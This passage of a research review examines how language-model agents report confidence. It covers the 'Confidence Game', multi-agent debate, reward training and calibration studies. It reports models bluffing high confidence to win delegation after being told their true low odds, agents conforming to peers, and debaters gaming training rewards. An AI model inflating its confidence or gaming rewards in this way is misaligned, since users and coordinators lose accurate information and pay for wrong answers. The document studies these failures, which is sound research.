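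The bluffing rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Under four other prompts, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five. When the researchers asked only for a report, the rate rose with δ and hardly changed with the user's belief in the agent's honesty. When they also asked how likely the user was to delegate, the rate rose with her belief in the agent's honesty and hardly changed with δ. Under a sixth prompt, which did not explain what the user wanted, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth, and Arghal and colleagues left those results out.

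### Mathematics questions

The model had so far been told its chance of success. In a further test, it had to estimate this chance itself on multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. It answered the questions both when asked plainly and as a strategic agent in the game, giving a confidence from 0 to 1 each time. This produced 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

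| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between them | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.061. Confidence rose by 0.035, which accounts for little more than a third of the change. Arghal and colleagues could not explain the drop in accuracy, which persisted when they shortened the game prompt, removed the limit on output length or dropped the instruction to reason.

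The reports separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, which is better evidence that they were distorted. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved. A user of these reports would have had much less information about which answers were right, even if she knew the reports were inflated and corrected for it.

On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases may be noise. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's confidence changes noticeably when it is asked the same question again, and on questions selected for low confidence, the second figure will tend to be higher.

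### What bluffing costs the user

The worked example shows that bluffing can hurt a user even when she understands the game perfectly. With honest agents, she delegates the easy half of her tasks for an expected 7 each and does the rest herself for 4 each, averaging 5.5, which is 1.5 more than without an agent. If strategic agents always bluff, she delegates three quarters of her tasks for an expected 5 each and averages 4.75, so her gain falls to 0.75. Knowing that they bluff doesn't help her, because delegating after a high report is still her best choice. Arghal and colleagues call this kind of loss information destruction.

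A user who takes reports at face value can lose more. If only 30% of tasks are easy, she would average 4.9 with honest agents. If the agents bluff, she keeps delegating after high reports and averages 3.85. A user who knew about the bluffing would do every task herself and average 4. Arghal and colleagues call the 0.15 difference exploitation, and the user can avoid it by learning how agents report.

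The researchers applied this accounting to the model's measured reports over both rounds of the game. A user who believed the reports lost 68% of what she would have gained from honest agents. Information destruction accounted for 71% of that loss and exploitation for the other 29%. The share due to information destruction was 59% when the user's belief in honesty was 0.1 and 95% when it was 0.9, so teaching users to be sceptical would recover little of the loss when trust is high.

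It could still help where trust is low. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which receivers trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, so the user who believes what she reads is not just a theoretical extreme.

If every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports loses 562% of the possible gain when no agents are able and 36% when all are. She does better than she would without an agent only if more than 64% are able. Above 73%, she also does better than a user who knows how strategic agents report but misjudges how many are able, because that user turns away agents worth hiring.

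The 68% figure rests partly on assumptions. The model made only first-round reports, and Arghal and colleagues assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second round, which accounts for 66% of the loss. They also used the able agent's reports for less able agents. In a check with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was less able. However, the prompt behind the 68% figure produced the least bluffing, and the loss reached 85% with another prompt.

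### Changing the user's incentives

The Confidence Game treats the user's behaviour as a rational response and examines what the agent will report. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) instead fix the assistant's rule for signalling uncertainty and examine how the user responds. In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, an assistant recommends an answer and signals how unsure it is, and the user can take the answer as it stands or check it first at a cost. They argue that users learn policies for relying on such signals over repeated decisions, and that designers should treat the signals, the feedback and the payoffs as parts of one mechanism.

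Suppose a user loses 1 unit of utility by verifying an answer and 5 by accepting a wrong one. A user who trusts the reported uncertainty should verify whenever it is above 0.2. But people may not do this if they never find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

In a pilot study with 180 participants, the researchers told users after each item whether the assistant had been right and scored the users' own decisions. This made users check more often and roughly halved the rate at which they accepted wrong recommendations unchecked. The study supports the claim that incentives and feedback change how people use an uncertainty signal. It didn't test whether an assistant would misstate its uncertainty, because the signalling rule never changed.

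Feedback on every item would not be enough to make honest reporting an equilibrium in the Confidence Game, where the user sees outcomes only after delegating. When strategic agents report high on every easy task, all low reports come from hard tasks, which honest and strategic agents fail equally often. The user would therefore learn nothing new about an agent's honesty from seeing how it would have done on those tasks, and the agent would have as much to gain from bluffing as before. Letting the user check a high report before paying the fee would help more, since an agent would then earn nothing from a bluff that she caught.

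## Confidence exchanged during debate

In a debate, other agents read an agent's reported confidence, whereas in the Confidence Game a single user reads it and decides. The other agents may then change their answers and report a new confidence, which can influence the next speaker. Most debates begin with a round in which every agent answers alone. In later rounds, each agent reads the others' answers and arguments, and sometimes their confidence, before answering again, much as in GAM-Agent's debate loop.

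Suppose a question has two possible answers. Agent A gives the right one a probability of 0.6, and agent B prefers the wrong one. A listener with no opinion of its own, who treats their reports as independent evidence, can combine them by adding their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so they are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. A's report contributes 0.41 in favour of the right answer.

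| B's report for the wrong answer | B's log-odds for the right answer | Sum with A's 0.41 | Pooled probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 0.60 | −0.41 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.80 | −1.39 | −0.98 | 27% |
| 0.95 | −2.94 | −2.54 | 7% |

If B believes 0.55, it can overturn the group's answer by reporting anything above 0.6. Reporting 0.95 also makes the group nearly certain of the wrong answer. (This example and the other small ones below are calculations that do not come from the papers.)

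Another round can make things worse. If A accepts the pooled figure, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.93. If B then treats A's new opinion as fresh evidence and combines it with its own 0.95, B reaches 0.996. Neither agent has learned anything about the question, and B is counting its own report, repeated by A, as support.

### Why plain debate may not help

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2025 proof by Choi and colleagues that debate does not change agents' expected chance of being right if the agents are identical and give every answer the same weight.

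The proof treats each agent as an urn of balls. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. After each round, every agent adds one ball for each answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, so six of each agent's ten balls are then for the right answer. The agents' chances can rise or fall depending on how many first-round answers are right, but the average stays at 0.6, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

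Sharing confidence can change the expected chance of being right if more confident answers carry more weight. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.6, that chance rises from 0.60 to 0.64 after one round. If those figures are reversed, it falls to 0.56. If every agent claims certainty, all answers carry equal weight again and the chance stays at 0.60. Inflating confidence can therefore cancel the benefit of sharing it, even when no agent gains an advantage over its rivals.

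Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that the expected chance of being right rises whenever confidence is positively correlated with correctness. The claim usually holds, but the proof replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which isn't always valid. Suppose two agents start with half a ball for each answer. Right answers come with a confidence of 1 or 0.01, equally often, and wrong ones always come with 0.49. Right answers have the higher average confidence, 0.505, yet the expected chance of being right falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

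The urn model also leaves out the arguments, which real agents read. In one published example, five agents disagreed about the phase of a Moon that sets at noon. One agent gave the right answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2 out of 10. The two wrong answers had total confidence scores of 5 and 6. An agent that had answered "full" read the arguments, switched to third quarter and reported a confidence of 8. Weighting by confidence would have made this switch the least likely one.

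### Evidence that sharing confidence helps

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested a system called ConfMAD. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, with one opening round and two rounds in which the models responded in turn. Each answer included a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the prompt told debaters to pay special attention to these scores. The system returned the final answer with the higher confidence score.

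The confidence was either a number the model stated or the length-adjusted probability of its answer tokens. The researchers also tried three ways of calibrating this confidence using separate questions. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw confidence into a probability of being right. Histogram binning groups confidence values into ranges and replaces each value with the share of correct answers in its range. Temperature scaling, which they could use only with token probabilities, flattens or sharpens the model's distribution over tokens. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with stated confidence. BIGGSM contains long arithmetic problems, and BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

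| GPT-4o-mini's partner and test | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with raw confidence | Debate with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama, BBH | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi, BBH | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
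| Phi, MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Sharing confidence helped in nearly every case, and uncalibrated confidence already gave most of the gain. Some of the gain may come from how the system picks an answer, because without confidence it settled disagreements between the two models by a coin toss. But the debaters themselves also improved. Llama's own final accuracy on BBH rose from 69.3% without confidence to 75.0% with calibrated stated confidence. On BIGGSM, Phi would still have done better working alone.

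Zhu and colleagues trained models to report more accurate confidence instead of correcting the figures afterwards. Five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B debated for five rounds and stated their confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewarded the models for right answers and for confidence that matched their correctness. It lowered the calibration error of Llama's stated confidence from 0.257 to 0.167 on a set of hard questions, which is still a large error.

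| Model and test | Plain debate (%) | Majority vote (%) | Debate with trained confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 84.7 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 72.7 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.9 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Llama, MMLU | 68.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama, GPQA | 31.6 | 29.0 | 35.2 |

Plain debate often did worse than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, which takes much less compute. Debate with trained confidence beat the vote in all six comparisons, though by a point or less in three of them. The training data did not include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

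Training alone might explain some of the improvement, so the researchers also trained models to choose the best answer without any reward for confidence. Both versions began the debate with a deliberately varied set of answers. The version with confidence scored 0.1 to 5.2 points higher in 15 of 16 comparisons and 0.1 points lower in the other. This is the study's best evidence that confidence itself was useful.

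### Comparing confidence across models

A system that follows the most confident agent needs a reported confidence of 0.8 to mean the same thing from every model. Calibrating each model separately only matches its confidence to its average accuracy at each confidence level, which doesn't guarantee that 0.8 means the same thing across models.

Suppose agent A reports 0.6 on 100 questions and gets 60 right. Agent B reports 0.9 on the first 50, getting 45 right, and 0.5 on the last 50, getting 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But A could have got all of the first 50 right and only 10 of the last 50. A coordinator that follows the higher report then takes B's answers on the first 50 and A's on the last 50, and gets 45 + 10 = 55 right, fewer than A alone (60) or B alone (70).

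In ConfMAD, Lin and Hooi counted how often the right model was also the more confident one when two models disagreed. For GPT-4o-mini and Phi on MMLU, using token probabilities, this was 61% in the opening round without calibration and 67% with Platt scaling. After one round of debate, it was 27% without calibration and 57% with Platt scaling. On BBH, it was 51% with Platt scaling after one round, which is about chance. The disagreements that remain after a round are probably harder, but they are also the ones that confidence is supposed to settle.

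Calibration can make comparisons of confidence between models less reliable. When the researchers applied histogram binning to stated confidence on BIGGSM, the correct model had the higher confidence in only 22 of 82 opening disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and Phi. Accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 69.3% for debate without confidence.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) gives indirect evidence of the same problem from 30 pairs of models on five tests. The researchers calibrated each debater's confidence and compared several ways of choosing the final answer. The table shows the change in weighted F1, an accuracy measure, relative to the better model in each pair working alone. BoolQ consists of yes-no questions about a text.

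| Final answer after debate | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| From the debater that did better on practice questions | −4.82 | +4.37 |
| From the debater with the higher calibrated confidence | −5.05 | +4.10 |
| Coin toss if the debaters disagree | −20.29 | +2.43 |

Relying on calibrated confidence was much better than tossing a coin, so the confidence carried information from one model to another. But it was no better than always following the stronger model. This may be because calibration mostly lowers the weaker model's reported confidence, which helps the coordinator identify the better model overall but does little to show which model is right on a particular question.

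Even two copies of one model may not report comparable confidence if they have different roles. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one agent argue for an essay's score and another look for flaws in the argument. They measured confidence from the token probabilities and had a separate model judge the reasoning. They then tested whether low confidence revealed serious reasoning failures, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good case ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.804 for the agent arguing for the score and 0.634 for the critic. These results cover only essay scoring, and the judge rated the quality of the reasoning, not whether the score was correct. Still, a coordinator that gave both agents' confidence equal weight would be relying too heavily on the critic's, which was a much poorer signal.

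### False consensus

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence if they have talked to one another than if they answered independently. If three agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers and answer independently, a unanimous answer is right 77% of the time. If two of them copy the third, they always agree, but their answer is right only 60% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found that the share of votes for the winning answer was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that answer's accuracy. They compared agents that answered independently with agents connected in four ways, including an open debate and a chain. With independent agents on GSM8K, the vote share was too low because the agents that were wrong gave different wrong answers. With a chain on TruthfulQA, a test built around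 common misconceptions, it was too high because agents passed on the same mistake.

Their remedy, CAGE-CAL, is a trained model that estimates whether the group's answer is right. It uses the agents' answers and confidence, the links between them, how often they have failed together on similar questions, and how the same agents answered without communicating. Averaged over five tests, raw vote share had a calibration error of 18.0 percentage points and an AUROC of 0.728. A simple rescaling of the vote share reduced the calibration error to 7.0 points but made it no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. CAGE-CAL had a calibration error of 5.6 points and an AUROC of 0.836. Most of the improvement in AUROC came from information about the agents that had communicated, since a version with only that information reached 0.813. Adding the run without communication raised the AUROC to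 0.819.

Elahi and colleagues used a simpler correction, multiplying the summed log-odds by a discount w that they chose on practice questions. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two agents agree and each reports 0.8, pooling their reports as independent evidence gives 94%, and a discount of 0.65 reduces this to 86%. In the opening example, where B reports 0.95 for the wrong answer, the same discount raises the probability of the right answer from 7% to 16%. For one of their pooling methods, the discount cut the calibration error roughly in half. It did not change which answer won, so it cannot correct the result when a confident agent has already made the wrong answer win.

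False consensus can be severe among copies of a small model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three rounds of debate in teams of ten identical agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each agent saw its peers' answers, short arguments and stated confidence. In the worst setting, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. Often some agent had the right answer but the team outvoted it, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. Agents that reconsidered their answers alone did at least as well as agents that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

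Conformity was a best response in GAM-Agent's game because the game rewarded agreement. These agents were not rewarded for agreeing, and Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute their conformity to training methods that teach models to please the people they talk to.

### Confidence that rises as the debate goes on

Listening to an opponent should sometimes make a debater less confident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using ten models and six policy motions. In each debate, two models took opposite sides and gave three speeches each. After every speech, each model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

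The contest is zero-sum and exactly half of all debaters win, so the confidence of well-calibrated debaters has to average 50%.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies told that their chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies that see each other's figures | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

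In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a confidence of at least 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong, because each model reported its confidence after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Two honest debaters could therefore both have good reason to be confident in a particular debate. But honest debaters would not be overconfident on average, and these models clearly were.

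The figures may be a slightly odd measure of belief because the prompt asked models to think of them as dollar amounts, to encourage restraint. As in the betting schemes, the best stake need not match the probability of winning. But copies told that they had a 50% chance of winning started at exactly 50.0 on average, which suggests that they mostly treated the number as a probability.

Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence to 3 points. The rise therefore seems to come at least partly from the models focusing on their own case.

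Confidence also persists when agents cooperate. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness. Debate made confidence slightly more informative, raising its AUROC from 0.535 to 0.606. But answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

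### What the debaters had to gain

None of these studies derives an equilibrium for confidence reports, and most assume that agents report cooperatively. In some, the agents could not choose their confidence figure. Keramati and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities, so their agents did not lie about it, despite the paper's title. Huang and colleagues calculated one confidence figure for the whole group after it had answered.

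Other agents chose what confidence to report but had no payoff that depended on it. In ConfMAD, the more confident debater decides the answer, which is Top-K selection with K = 1, but the prompts offer no reward for being selected. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents could influence their peers by reporting high confidence but gained nothing by it. Elahi and colleagues wrote their prompts to encourage collaboration. In one version of their system, a much more confident agent argues its case while the other only listens. This would give a strategic agent another reason to exaggerate, but their agents were not competing for anything. Overconfidence in these systems is therefore not by itself evidence of strategy.

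Zhu and colleagues based part of the training reward on each agent's reported confidence. They used a logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so an agent does best on average by reporting its true belief. If an agent has belief q and reports r, its expected score before scaling is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). At q = 0.6, this is −0.67 for an honest report and −0.98 for a report of 0.9. Training offered no reward for persuading others, so an agent had no reason to inflate its confidence. The models still exploited the rewards by giving only a final answer, without discussing one another's arguments, until the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced".

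Prasad and Nguyen's debates come closest to a strategic setting, because the models were trying to win. In most conditions, opponents could not see each other's reported confidence, so a high figure could not intimidate anyone. If the models had been bluffing, they should have reported higher confidence when the opponent could see it. Copies of one model opened at 63.5 in public and 64.1 in private, a difference well within chance. When a model's private reasoning included a number, it differed from the reported figure 20.4% of the time when reports were public and 17.6% when they were private. Some models also wrote that they were adjusting their figures strategically. This suggests occasional bluffing, but bluffing can't explain overconfidence that was just as high in private.

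If debaters did gain from having their answer chosen, the order of speaking would matter. In the earlier selection example, two agents believe 0.7 and 0.6, being chosen is worth 0.04, and both also receive a Brier score with a weight of 1. There was no pure equilibrium when they reported at the same time. Here, each speaks once, in turn, knowing the other's belief. If the stronger agent speaks first and honestly reports 0.7, the weaker one overtakes it, because doing so worsens its expected Brier score by just over 0.01. So the stronger agent reports 0.8, which worsens its own expected Brier score by 0.01. The weaker agent would then lose more than 0.04 by overtaking, so it honestly reports 0.6. If the weaker agent speaks first, it would have to report 0.9 to avoid being overtaken, which would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.09. It therefore honestly reports 0.6, and the stronger agent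 honestly replies with 0.7.

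## Whether language models behave like the players in these games

The debaters in the last example choose their reports by comparing payoffs. A language model may not do this, and it is often unclear what its payoff would be. It could be a formula the designer writes, a goal stated in the prompt, or a tendency acquired in training, and these can conflict.

### What a model's payoff is

A payoff formula affects reports only when something optimises it, such as a training run or the program that chose the reports in Zhou and colleagues' replay tests. GAM-Agent's payoff appears in an appendix that its agents never see.

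A goal in the prompt reaches the model only as text. In the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues told the model to maximise its total weighted payoff and set that payoff at 0.10 for each round in which the user delegates. The model does not actually receive this payoff, so the effect depends on how readily it follows such instructions and on what else it learned in training. In Malenfant's game about costly queries, Fable 5 nearly always made the query even when it had correctly worked out that this lowered its payoff, so the payoff stated in the prompt did not determine its choices.

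Training comes closest to payoff maximisation in the ordinary sense, because it adjusts the model to raise a score. But the trained model need not try to raise that score. It keeps the behaviours that raised the score in training, and may keep them in settings where they no longer do.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair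 answer that contains invented facts. Developers who tune models to these benchmarks will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds). A model with a 0.6 chance of being right then expects −0.6 from answering and should abstain, while one with a 0.9 chance expects 0.6 and should answer.

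Right-or-wrong grading explains confident guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures. The figure doesn't affect the grade, so a model whose actual confidence is 0.6 scores the same whether it states 0.6 or 1. Training on human preferences is a more likely source of high figures. In this training, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. Reward models also give higher ratings to answers with high stated confidence, according to a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues cited in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). A model trained this way gets a higher reward for reporting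 high confidence, whatever its actual confidence, much like an agent competing for a slot.

Some confident errors occur without such an incentive. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

### Training on a proper score

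The table shows how the training reward changes the best report for a model whose actual confidence is 0.6. The bonus size of 0.1 is only illustrative.

| What training rewards | Expected reward | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 0.6 | Any |
| A right answer, plus a bonus for confidence | 0.6 + 0.1r | 1 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r) | 0.6 |
| Logarithmic score, plus the same bonus | 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r) + 0.1r | 0.62 |

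Zhu and colleagues used the logarithmic score to train their debaters. With the bonus added, the slope of the expected reward is 0.6/r − 0.4/(1 − r) + 0.1, which reaches zero at about 0.62 instead of 0.6.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions using the logarithmic score alone. The model answered each question and then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training rewarded only the confidence and treated the answer as fixed, so the model could not learn to score well by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

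| Method on TriviaQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1 |

Before training, the model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or more. Afterwards its scores covered a wider range and were nearly as well calibrated as the classifier's and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Two methods that corrected the reward model's bias toward high confidence left the calibration error at 0.326 and 0.361. Removing a reward for inflated confidence may therefore do little unless something also rewards accuracy, although results for rival methods often depend on how carefully the researchers set them up.

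The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. On medical exam questions that were not in the training data, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29, though AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but less well on some. Qwen-2.5-3B's error fell from 0.533 but was still 0.148.

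In these tests, the model's confidence affected only its score. A model with a firm habit of accurate reporting would resemble the honest type in the Confidence Game. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not test whether a model keeps this habit when a prompt offers it a fee for being chosen. Their results show that training can correct honest errors in reported confidence, which are a different problem from deliberate inflation.

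### Separating inflation from honest error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It reports an average confidence of 0.75 when nothing is at stake and 0.90 when a high report earns it a slot. With the incentive, it overstates its accuracy by 0.30, but 0.15 of that was already present without the incentive, so only the other 0.15 is evidence of inflation. Separating the two requires measuring confidence both with and without the incentive.

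Researchers have used three controls to do so.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model its true chance of success | The model doesn't know how able it is | The model may be playing a part or misreading the rules |
| Ask again about the same answer under neutral conditions | Ordinary overconfidence, and changes that come from asking twice | The neutral figure may not be a belief |
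| Ask the same question outside the game | Overconfidence that exists without the game | The answer may change too, and the prompts differ in other ways |

Telling the model its chance of success gives the clearest evidence that a false report is not an honest mistake. In the Confidence Game, the model claimed a 0.85 chance of success just after reading that its chance was 0.15. It could still have misunderstood the task, so Arghal and colleagues searched its replies for the mistaken idea that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth. They found this idea in 5.7% of the replies, and excluding those replies changed the bluffing rate only from 56.0% to 56.3%.

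This control makes the setup less realistic, because a real agent has to estimate its own chance. An agent that has just read an exact probability may behave differently from one with only a vague sense that its answer is weak.

Zhou and colleagues included a neutral condition in which the uncertainty was still real. They kept each answer and its supporting evidence the same across conditions. Reports made under the selection incentive differed from the frozen figures by 0.387 on average, about twice as much as the neutral reports did. The average rise over the neutral reports had a 95% confidence interval of 0.196 to 0.249, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

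Asking outside the game is the weakest of the three as Arghal and colleagues applied it to mathematics questions. The model answered each question again for each prompt, and most of the extra gap between confidence and accuracy came from worse answers rather than higher reported confidence. The plain prompt also had no user, rounds or payoffs, while under the game prompt the model had to predict the user's decision before reporting its confidence. A cleaner comparison would use the same answer under both conditions and keep the whole game prompt, but make the fee the same whether or not the user delegates.

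### Playing a part

The Confidence Game prompt assigns the model a role, "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", and explains that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. A model that inflates its confidence after reading this may just be following the assigned role. The experiment would then show that the model can follow such instructions, but would give little evidence of how it behaves without them.

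A company that profits from delegation could put the same text in a system prompt, which users never see. Those users would lose just as much whether the model was acting out a motive or really had one. The distinction does matter a great deal for predicting how ordinary agents behave when a coordinator ranks them by confidence and no prompt mentions competition.

Role-play and payoff-seeking also predict different responses to a change in payoffs. A model that is only playing a competitor should exaggerate about equally whatever the payoffs are. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, adding a Brier score to the same slot cut the average rise by about two thirds, so the models were responding to more than the competitive setting. This result does not rule out role-play, because a prompt that describes a scoring rule for accuracy may itself lead the model to play a careful forecaster.

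The Confidence Game gives mixed evidence. The model bluffed more when the current fee mattered more, as a payoff maximiser might. But its bluffing also depended on the prompt. Across 20 matched situations, telling the model that the user was rational changed its bluffing rate by only half a percentage point, while asking it to predict the user's decision lowered the rate by 21 points. The game was the same in each case, so a player with settled beliefs and a fixed payoff would have had no reason to change its report.

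Several experiments would help to answer the objection. The first could keep the payoffs but remove the "strategic" label and the instruction to maximise. The second could keep the label but make the fee unconditional. A role-player would still exaggerate, but a payoff maximiser would have no reason to. A third could pay the agent for not being selected, which should push its reports below the neutral level. The most convincing test would leave payoffs out of the prompt and let the model learn through training or repeated play that high reports win tasks.

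In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran a version of the first experiment using a game that doesn't involve confidence. The prompts listed what each outcome would earn but didn't tell the models to maximise their earnings or give them any role beyond study participant. The models still responded strongly to their own earnings. They may have been role-playing human participants in well-known experiments, but they evidently didn't need an explicit instruction to be strategic.

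### Choosing at random

Foster's game is a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants the two choices to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. In one version the payoffs in dollars, with Row's first, are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

There is no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player gains by switching. In the mixed equilibrium, each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent, so a player's mix depends on the opponent's payoffs and not on its own. Row plays Top half the time, which makes Column indifferent. Column plays Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of 18.75 from either Top or Bottom. Cutting Row's large prize from 80 to 20 would change Column's probability of Left to one half but leave Row's mix the same.

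Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played this game with reasoning switched on. When the prize was largest, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Their rates were close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found among human players in 2001. A Column player who expected Row to choose Top this often could always play Right and earn nearly 20 instead of the equilibrium 15.

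Foster read a sample of replies. In every reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in every reply from Haiku when it played Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action.

In a separate task, each model had no opponent and had to choose one letter with a given probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 picked the likelier letter every time. A tool that returned random numbers reduced the average error of all six models from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But having the tool did not ensure that they played the equilibrium in matching pennies. Haiku and Luna usually drew a number and came close to the equilibrium, while Gemma 4 drew one in only 7% of its decisions when the prize was large and kept choosing Top.

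An average can hide this failure. When the payoffs were symmetric, Gemma 4 as Row always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed Top first half the time, so Gemma 4 chose Top in half of its replies, exactly as equilibrium requires.

Some of the equilibria for confidence reports also require randomising. A patient strategic agent in the Confidence Game bluffs at a precise rate that depends on the user's beliefs, and two agents with similar beliefs competing for one slot may have no pure equilibrium. Foster's results give reason to doubt that models would find and follow such rates unaided. The model in the Confidence Game gave different reports when given the same prompt repeatedly, but its rates barely followed the equilibrium ones, so the variation may have come from the randomness of text generation.

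Like the players in these games, language models probably respond to their own payoffs, and inflating confidence to win a slot requires nothing more. Copies of one model are likely to share the same habits, so a coordinator could use records from some copies to correct the reports of others, at least until a new prompt changes those habits.

### When honesty is the best choice

Truthful mechanisms require less of a player than a mixed equilibrium does, because the agent only has to recognise that no lie would help it. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with rules for assigning applicants to places. Five agents each received their true preferences and submitted a ranking, which could be false. The rule then assigned each agent one place.

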